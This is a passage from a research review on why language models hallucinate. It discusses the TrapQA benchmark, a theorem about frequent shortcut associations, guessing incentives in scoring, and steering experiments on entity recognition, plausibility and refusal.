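The evidence for the connections has a similar limitation. Replacing a prompt token shows that the token affects the answer, but it also changes everything else the model computes from that token, so it does not show that the model uses the idea of a technology entrepreneur as an intermediate step to "Musk". Changing the model's internal representation of that idea while keeping the prompt the same would test this more directly.

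Bhatia and colleagues plausibly attribute the error to frequent pairings in the training text, but they report no counts of these pairings and no separate test of what the model had learned about Ganor. Their main experiments used four models with at most about a billion parameters, and a model of that size may have learned nothing about him. In that case, "Elon Musk" would be a guess that fits the description rather than an answer that displaced a known fact. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* that most work on overshadowing observes models as they answer and gives little insight into how the effect develops during training.

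### Two similar scientists and one decisive fact

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models knew the relevant facts. Their benchmark, TrapQA, has one part about scientists and another about everyday decisions. None of the models used web search or other tools.

For the first part, the researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and related data. They removed the names and looked for pairs with similar profiles. To avoid pairs that matched only because little was recorded about them, they multiplied each similarity by n / (n + 7), where n is the number of kinds of information in the shorter profile. A similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.6 when n is 14, but only 0.2 when n is 2.

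Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had won it and whether Witten had.

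Removing faulty items left 2,925 questions. The table gives the results for four models, each with two amounts of reasoning. The fourth column includes only questions for which the model answered both separate fact questions correctly.

| Model and setting | Wrong scientist, all questions | Both facts correct when asked separately | Wrong scientist despite both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 76.34% | 18.99% |
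| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 86.26% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 59.52% | 34.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 79.28% | 6.04% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 97.13% | 2.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 97.74% | 2.59% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 85.54% | 7.91% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 87.04% | 6.25% |

Depending on the setting, 36 to 80 percent of all errors occurred even though the model had answered both fact questions correctly. The shares were highest for Gemini, which made few errors overall and answered nearly all the fact questions correctly. The error rates in the last column therefore better show how well each model used the facts it could state. DeepSeek without reasoning did poorly by that measure. It was wrong on 34 percent of the questions whose facts it had stated correctly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Guessing would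 give an error rate of 50 percent.

Supplying both full profiles in the prompt reduced the error rate to zero in six of the eight settings and to at most 3.38 percent in the other two. Models can therefore compare the candidates when given the facts, but they have difficulty retrieving the right fact while choosing between two people. Hu and colleagues extended the test to athletes, musicians and buildings, where GPT-5.2 chose correctly on 93, 90 and 83 percent of the questions, respectively.

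Correct answers to the fact questions may overstate what the models know, because each question requires only a yes or a no. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other should guess right about half the time. In the extreme case, every item with exactly one correct answer reflects a wrong guess of this kind, and an equal number of lucky guesses are among the items with two correct answers. If models also choose the wrong scientist equally often in both groups, lucky guesses would account for 468 of DeepSeek's 600 errors on supposedly known facts without reasoning, and 266 of Claude's 424 at the low setting. They could account for all such errors by DeepSeek with reasoning and Claude at the high setting.

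This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because some wrong answers must reflect firm but false beliefs. Even so, 132 of DeepSeek's errors and 158 of Claude's remain in the two weaker settings, so these two models, at least, sometimes fail to use facts they have learned. Asking each fact question several times in different words would give a better estimate for the stronger settings.

### Fame and the choice of scientist

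In all eight settings, Hu and colleagues found that errors were less common when the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one. They measured fame by the length of a person's Wikipedia page, its page views and its external links. For Claude at the low setting, the error rate was 17 percent when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34 percent otherwise. If models simply chose the more frequent name, the opposite pattern should appear.

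A likely reason is that models know more about famous people, including the fact that rules them out. Almost any model will know that Einstein won the Nobel Prize. When a model got only one of the two fact questions right, it also did worse if it missed the fact that excluded the wrong scientist. Fame had a similar effect on retrieval in the study by He and colleagues, where models recognised a marriage more readily when the famous spouse's name came first. When a model knows both scientists, the known-entity signal can't help it choose between them, since the signal should be active for both names.

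Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award or institution, rather than from fame in general. Their results are compatible with this, but they did not count such associations in any training text. The errors might also come from having to recall and compare several facts at once. Reasoning reduced Claude's errors on known facts from 19.0 to 2.6 percent and DeepSeek's from 34.5 to 6.0 percent, as one would expect if the models had answered before finding the decisive fact when they did not reason. Both explanations may be right, since a strong association could matter most when a model has little opportunity to check it.

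### Everyday decisions

The second part of TrapQA puts the decisive information in the prompt. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although this would leave the car at home.

To find tempting associations, the researchers started from a large collection of words that people associate with one another. GPT turned these into scenarios with two options, and the researchers removed unclear scenarios with Claude's help. In one scenario, a utility trailer's brake battery needs testing at an inspection pad. The owner should tow the trailer there instead of walking, because the trailer has to be present for the test.

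DeepSeek without reasoning answered 36.4 percent of the 500 questions wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2 percent, GPT-5.2 8.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6 percent. On 211 of the questions, at least one model was wrong. Most of these errors are unlikely to come from missing knowledge about the world. The trailer scenario, for example, requires knowing only that nobody can test a battery that isn't there.

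Some of the other answers are more debatable. One scenario asks how to tell a lighting operator about a spare cable during a live performance, and the expected answer is a text message over the headset system instead of a tap on the shoulder. This answer depends more on theatre custom than on physical necessity. Measuring how often people get the same questions wrong would show how many have an answer that most people accept. The word associations also came from people, so they don't show which associations are frequent in a model's training text.

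### The theorem behind TrapQA

Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for both kinds of error. In their account, a prompt z contains cues, which they call keys, and each key k calls up a task t, meaning a relation or line of reasoning the model has learned. The distance of 50 meters calls up the choice between walking and driving, while "car wash" calls up the need to bring the car. The model's answer y combines these paths, each weighted by how likely it is given the prompt:

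P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z, k, t)

Before the prompt has any influence, each path has a prior weight π(k, t) equal to its share of the training text. The theorem compares the correct path, marked *, with a shortcut, marked s, that is more frequent in training:

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z, k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z, k*, t*)] ≳ 1

In words, the wrong answer is at least about as probable as the right one. The first fraction is at least 1 because a shortcut is by definition more frequent. The second is at least 1 because Hu and colleagues assume that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as confidently as the correct path does to its own.

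The prompt should normally change this comparison. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two paths after reading a prompt are the prior odds multiplied by how much better the prompt fits one path than the other. Suppose the shortcut is eight times as frequent, but the decisive fact fits the correct path twenty times better. The odds of the shortcut are then 8 / 20, or 0.4, so the correct path is more likely. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two keys or of the two tasks. That leaves only frequency and confidence, which both favor the shortcut by assumption, so the conclusion follows almost directly.

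The proof also treats a factor that can reverse the result as harmless. Suppose two keys are equally common. The shortcut key occurs with the shortcut task in 60 percent of cases and with the correct task in 30 percent. The correct key occurs with the correct task in 20 percent of cases and never with the shortcut task. The shortcut pair is therefore three times as frequent as the correct pair. But if the model considers only these two tasks, as the theorem assumes, the shortcut key leads to the shortcut task with a probability of 60 / 90, or two-thirds, and the correct key leads to the correct task with certainty. Given equal confidence in the resulting answers, the correct answer is more probable.

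Hu and colleagues also derive a looser version for cases where context can matter more generally. If the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by at most B, the shortcut is certain to dominate only when it is more than B² times as frequent. With B = 3, it must be more than nine times as frequent, so an advantage of eight no longer guarantees an error. This version is more realistic, but applying it to an actual model would require estimating B.

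The researchers also say that the strict assumption fits pairs of cues that rarely occurred together in training. When two cues often occurred together, the model may have learned which one matters in context. If so, among equally well-known scientists, errors should be more common for pairs that writers seldom mention together. Researchers could test this with an open model such as OLMo, whose training text is searchable. TrapQA cannot confirm the theorem, because the developers of the models it tests do not publish the training text, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the relevant frequencies.

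### Errors on rare facts without a competing answer

A model can also get a rare fact wrong when no frequent wrong answer displaces it. Kalai and Vempala's statistical account of errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, uses a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, the chance that the next one concerns someone new is about 20 percent. A calibrated model must therefore assign about that much probability to birthdays missing from its training data. Because the data doesn't show which dates are right, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates, nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

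Kalai and colleagues extended the account in 2025 by linking how models produce answers to how they judge statements. They consider a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's probabilities to tell them apart. A base model's error rate when it produces answers is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. For example, a model that has not learned an arbitrary birthday can't recognise the correct date, so it also makes errors when it produces one.

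They also explain why models keep guessing after later training. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance would. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. With a penalty of three points, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. This would discourage invented birthdays, but it would help less with the choice between Einstein and Witten if the model is confident in the wrong name.

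The two accounts predict different patterns of error. A model that is guessing a birthday should often give different dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did when Kalai and colleagues asked it for the same birthday three times. A frequent competing association should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tried generating several answers and selecting the one most consistent with the others. This lowered Llama-2-7B's score on five of their seven tests, including the artificial sentences, where the score fell from 20.8 to 16.4 percent. If most of the generated answers contain the same error, selecting the most consistent one will not remove it.

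Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B on the questions about scientists. A standard method for detecting hallucinations measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. It scored 0.53 at identifying wrong choices, where 0.5 is chance. However, errors can't vary much when the model chooses between two names, so open questions would distinguish the accounts better.

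The artificial sentences come closest to separating rarity from competition. In the sets that Zhang and colleagues describe, the rare sentence appears once, whether there are two common sentences or a hundred, but the common ending replaces the rare one more often as the number of common sentences grows. Absolute rarity alone does not predict that increase, although a fact that appeared more often might have resisted the competition better. Varying the numbers of rare and common sentences independently would show how much each contributes.

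## 2026: Tests of whether plausibility and entity recognition are separate mechanisms

Recognising both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten is not enough for a model to identify which of them won the Nobel Prize, so entity recognition alone cannot explain the errors in TrapQA. But this doesn't show that plausibility works through a separate mechanism, because a model could have a single internal measure of familiarity that responds to both names and statements and is too coarse to distinguish two famous physicists.

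### What counts as separate

Researchers would need evidence from behaviour, activations and interventions to show that plausibility and entity recognition are separate mechanisms. Each factor has to change the model's error rate while the other stays fixed. For example, a model should wrongly affirm attested statements more often than unattested ones even when both concern equally well-known people. The two factors should also have different signals in the model's activations, and changing one signal should leave the other factor's effect intact. If researchers strengthen the signal for unknown entities, the model may decline more questions, but the gap between attested and unattested statements should stay the same.

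None of these tests is enough by itself to show that the mechanisms are separate. A single signal could pass the behavioural test if familiar names and plausible statements each raised it. Different directions in the activations may also feed the same later computation. Interventions give the most direct evidence, but a very strong one can disrupt a model in ways largely unrelated to either mechanism.

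### Three accounts and their predictions

In a single-signal account, exposure to a name, a phrase or a whole statement raises the same general familiarity signal, which makes the model more likely both to answer and to affirm. Neither McKenna and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues propose this. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a graded measure of exposure, not truth, but only for entities.

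In a two-mechanism account, entity recognition affects whether a model declines to answer, and plausibility independently affects which statements it affirms. Ferrando and colleagues' work is compatible with this account, since they connect entity recognition with an important subset of hallucinations, those in which the model lacks the requested information, and note that the signal may be specific to recalling facts. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) argues for a related division between entity familiarity and factual reliability, but reliability there means giving correct answers, which is different from plausibility.

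In a two-stage account, entity recognition determines whether the model answers, and plausibility then determines the content of the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) comes close to this account by separating the opening of an answer from the knowledge behind it, but it does not claim that entity recognition controls the opening.

Different kinds of error can also come from the same mechanism. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call a confident error a semantic illusion if some rewording or change of settings produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. Existing methods were far more successful at correcting semantic illusions than confabulations. But one mechanism could produce both if the model stores some facts more weakly than others.

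The accounts make different predictions about combinations of entities and statements. The next table gives an example of each combination.

| | Attested statement | Unattested statement |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity | India exports rice. | Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples. |
| Unknown entity | A much-copied sentence about a village the model otherwise knows nothing about | Staakess exports rice. |

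Suppose that each statement follows an irrelevant premise, and the model may answer yes, answer no or decline. Yes is always wrong.

| How often the model says yes | Known, attested | Known, unattested | Unknown, attested | Unknown, unattested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single signal | Most often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Least often |
| Two mechanisms | Often | Rarely | Fairly often | Rarely |
| Two stages | Often | Rarely | Rarely, because it declines | Rarely, because it declines |

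If the model can't decline to answer, the two-stage and two-mechanism accounts predict much the same results. If it can, they differ mainly on attested statements about unknown entities. Such statements are hard to find, but a model that can't recall any facts about an entity might still confirm a particular sentence about it, since recognising a fact is easier than producing it. Researchers could also train a model on one repeated sentence about an invented village, although enough repetition might make the village known.

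### Where the 2023 name replacements fit

McKenna and colleagues put frequent and rare names into their inference items. The frequent names roughly fit the known, unattested combination, and the rare names are closer to the unknown, unattested one. All three models accepted fewer inferences with the frequent names, whereas a single-signal account predicts that they would accept more. They also accepted a smaller share of the invalid inferences with frequent names, by 4 to 10 percentage points, calculated from the precision and recall that McKenna and colleagues report.

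This counts against the single-signal account but doesn't fit a simple two-mechanism account either, because the names made a difference even though neither set of statements was attested. If the models rejected the claims about Helsinki as implausible, they may have had to recognise the city first. In that case, recognition supplies information for judging plausibility, even if the two have different signals.

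The effect of word frequency persisted when labels such as "location X" replaced the names, so the frequency bias does not require a recognised entity. This also supports separate mechanisms. However, the labels removed the entities instead of holding recognition constant, and relative word frequency is not the same as the plausibility of a complete statement.

The inference task also differs from the recall tasks in which researchers found entity recognition, because a response of "neutral" is a judgment about the premise, not a statement that the model lacks information. The 2023 experiments did not check which facts the models could recall about the frequent and rare names. Their results therefore make separate mechanisms more likely but do not rule out that the signal behind refusals contributes to the inference errors.

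### Invented entities and easy answers

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models only on invented entities, so the correct response is always to decline. Its benchmark, SyntHal, varies the relation in the question, such as which country a landmark is in or who runs a company, and has 200 questions for each of 15 relations.

They expected more invented answers for relations with a linear structure inside the model. A relation is linear to the extent that a single rule converts the activation for its subject, s, into the activation for its object, o:

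ô = W·s + b

Here, W and b are the same for every pair in the relation. Lu and colleagues fitted them to facts about real entities, such as landmarks and their countries, and tested them on facts they had held back. Their score is the average improvement in cosine similarity:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

If a landmark's activation has a similarity of 0.1 to its country's, and the rule produces a vector with a similarity of 0.9, the improvement is 0.8. Scores in the examples range from 0.62 for company chief executives to 0.94 for the countries of landmarks. One model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States when asked about it.

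Across the relations, the score correlated with the rate of invented answers in all four models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The correlations were 0.58 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen, 0.66 for Gemma and 0.84 for Mistral. Lu and colleagues suggest that a shared rule lets the model produce a plausible answer even when it has stored no facts about the subject, and that this makes the missing facts harder to detect.

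These results are hard to reconcile with a strict two-stage account. If recognizing the entity alone determined whether the model answers, the relation should affect which country or person it names, but not how often it declines. One possible revision is that the first stage also depends on how easily the model comes up with an answer. The known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku might provide a signal of this, but Lu and colleagues did not examine that model or steer any of the models they studied.

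The number of possible answers may matter more than linearity. A landmark can be on only a few continents, for example, while almost any name could belong to a chief executive. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of answers, the association with linearity stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant with their five other controls for the range of answers. Both explanations concern how easily the model can find a plausible answer, so either would be evidence that its decision doesn't depend on the entity alone.

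The models may not have treated all the invented entities as equally unfamiliar. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only 5 of the 3,000 questions for possible matches with real entities, but the names ranged from ordinary combinations such as "Emily Brown" to "Bolo-03459". The association persisted when Lu and colleagues controlled for another model's ratings of how real or fictional the names looked, but those ratings don't measure the models' own recognition signals. Ferrando and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could check whether its known-entity latent is equally inactive across the relations.

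The prompt also encouraged guessing by telling the models to answer with a single short phrase. When Lu and colleagues instead told them to say "I don't know" if they lacked the answer, invented answers disappeared or nearly disappeared in most models. The correlations therefore apply to models under some pressure to answer.

Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 answers about real entities that differed from the dataset's answers. Another model judged 81 percent of them plausible, meaning they named something real of the right kind, such as the wrong country. This rate was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. The definition may explain part of this correlation, because any real country counts as plausible, while an invented father's name does not, even if it sounds ordinary.

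### Changing refusals without changing knowledge

Kazei examined small models more directly, using ConfabQA, which has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' supposed training cutoff. Without the last group, a model might appear to detect gaps in its knowledge when it is only reacting to a recent date. Kazei uses "confabulation" for any confident wrong answer, a broader sense than Kim and colleagues use.

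Qwen3-1.7B answered 30 percent of the questions correctly, answered 51 percent wrongly and refused 19 percent. Kazei trained a probe on the activations just before the answer to distinguish upcoming refusals from wrong answers. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question. He then pushed the activations towards or away from refusal once, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each type, with pushes about as large as the activation.

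| Original answer | Result | Push away from refusal | No push | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal as a whole | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is still a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Is still correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Pushing the model towards refusal mostly changed how its answers began. Many now began with "As", the first word of Qwen's usual refusal opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff", but then gave a wrong answer. Forcing the model to start with a refusal's opening words also produced full refusals about a third of the time. Pushing it in the other direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model could evidently have answered few of the refused questions correctly.

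Pushing the model away from refusal mostly did not affect its correct answers. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how a response opens and that what follows depends on whether the model has the fact. The result is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the model was already answering those questions and had no refusal to remove. The push towards refusal is more informative, because over half of the correct answers stayed correct under it, often after an opening that sounded like a refusal.

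Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder latents for one that marked wrong answers. One latent for the usual opening was active on every refusal, but the latents most associated with wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and formatting. He suggests that Qwen answers by default and produces a wrong answer when the fact is missing, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline by default. The search covered only one autoencoder at one layer. It was trained on the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the chat model's activations. A signal for wrong answers could be in the other half or spread over many latents.

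ConfabQA gives only indirect evidence about entity recognition. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all such questions mention a year. The year may therefore have triggered the refusals, whether or not the model recognised the people and places involved. Kazei did not measure how plausible the wrong answers were.

The main results also come from one very small model with its reasoning mode turned off. Qwen graded its own answers, although a stricter grader with web search gave mostly the same grades. In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no larger than the activation turned 30 to 40 percent of wrong answers into refusals, but pushes in the other direction left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place. Llama 3.2 3B refused so many questions that only 12 confident wrong answers were left to test. Kazei also had not systematically checked the benchmark's reference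 answers.

Kazei also used three methods to find a direction for refusal in Qwen. Two of the resulting directions were 81 degrees apart but had nearly the same effect on the model's answers. Finding separate directions for entity recognition and plausibility would therefore not prove that the two have separate mechanisms.

### Recognition signals that models may not use

A model can also have a clear signal for unknown entities that doesn't affect its behavior. Brzezinka tested four Polish-language Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, measuring how widely activity spreads across a layer. This measure separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of at least 0.95, even in the smallest model. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so strange-looking invented names cannot explain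 the result.

In 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, however, the models declined only twice. The smallest model answered correctly every time for none of the 42 famous athletes, or for six by a more lenient standard. The largest did so for 19, or 33 by the lenient standard. No internal measure reliably separated right from wrong answers about the famous athletes. These models clearly distinguished the entities but almost always answered, so recognition did not act as the first stage of a two-stage process. Training for refusal may connect recognition to refusal, as Ferrando and colleagues suggested.

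*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) also found that the direction for detecting invented entities differed from the one for controlling hallucination, whereas a single direction could be used to both detect and control the format of an answer.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the latents from Gemma 2 2B. Steering strongly with the unknown-entity latent raised refusals on questions about unknown entities from 33 to 79 percent, in line with the original result, but it pushed the latent far beyond the values it takes on ordinary prompts. When they set the latent to a value near the top of its normal range, refusals rose by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

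In a second test, they paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a latent's value from one into the other. Copying from the unknown entity to the known one shows how much of the difference in refusals the latent can produce:

installed share = (refusal rate after copying − refusal rate before) / (rate for unknown − rate for known)

Gemma refused 41 more of the 148 questions about unknown entities than of those about known ones. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value produced 12 percent of this difference, a net change of five questions. Removing it by copying in the opposite direction eliminated 7 percent. The corresponding figures for the known-entity latent were 5 and 20 percent, respectively. None of these changes was clearly different from zero.

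Another experiment compared two names for the same entity, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and the rarer "BFP4F". Models were 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common names, which also raised the value of the known-entity latent. The latent thus responds to how familiar a name is, even when the entity stays the same. Copying the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt did not improve accuracy, but copying the entire activation recovered almost all of the gain. The activation at the name therefore contains information that improves accuracy, but little of it is in this latent.

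Che and Li also calculated directions from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the direction to its value for unknown entities produced 89 percent of the difference in refusals, while removing that value eliminated 7 percent. In Gemma, the figures were 27 and 61 percent. Llama can still refuse when this direction changes at one token, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. These results weaken the case that the published latents are the mechanism itself, but they don't show that the models lack entity recognition.

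### An experiment that could decide

No published study seems to have steered entity recognition and measured the effect on attestation bias, or changed plausibility and measured the effect on refusals about unknown entities. The two lines of research have mostly used different models and tasks. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared directions for plausibility and logical validity, but did not compare either with a direction for entity recognition.

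Llama 3.1 8B would be a reasonable starting point, because Che and Li could change its refusals while keeping the recognition signal within its normal range. Researchers would first sort entities by whether the model can recall facts about them, asking for each fact in about ten wordings, the number at which Kim and colleagues found that their labels became fairly stable. They would then collect true and attested, plausible but unattested, and implausible statements about known and unknown entities, where such statements exist.

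Each statement would come after an irrelevant premise, as in the 2023 experiments, and the model could answer yes or no, or decline. Half of the questions should ask whether the statement fails to follow from the premise, so that a tendency to say yes is not mistaken for an effect of plausibility. The same entities would also appear in ordinary questions, and the researchers would count how often the model refuses to answer.

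The researchers would change recognition by copying only the recognition component of the activation between known and unknown names, because copying the whole activation would also transfer facts about the known person. They would change plausibility using a direction calculated from plausible and implausible statements about equally familiar entities. They would apply both changes to both tasks and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same size.

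| Effect of changing recognition | Effect of changing plausibility | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Only refusals change | Only affirmed statements change | Separate mechanisms |
| Both change | Both change | One signal, or a later step that both use |
| Both change | Only affirmed statements change | Recognition comes first, perhaps by giving access to stored facts |
| Only refusals change | Both change | An easy answer makes the model less likely to decline |

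If changing the recognition signal did not alter refusals even in ordinary questions, the experiment would provide little evidence about inference, because the intervention would have failed. A weak effect could also be due to backup signals elsewhere in the model. To look for these, the researchers could use a test Che and Li call downstream rescue. They would disturb the recognition signal in an early layer, restore its normal value in a later one and measure how much of the original behaviour returns.

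The experiment would also need many more items than Che and Li's 148 Gemma pairs. Suppose a model wrongly affirms 40 percent of attested statements and 20 percent of unattested ones, similar to the rates in 2023, and changing recognition reduces this gap from 20 to 10 percentage points. An 80 percent chance of detecting that reduction at the 5 percent significance level would require about 640 statements of each type, treating the runs with and without the change in recognition as independent samples. Using the same statements in both runs should lower that number.
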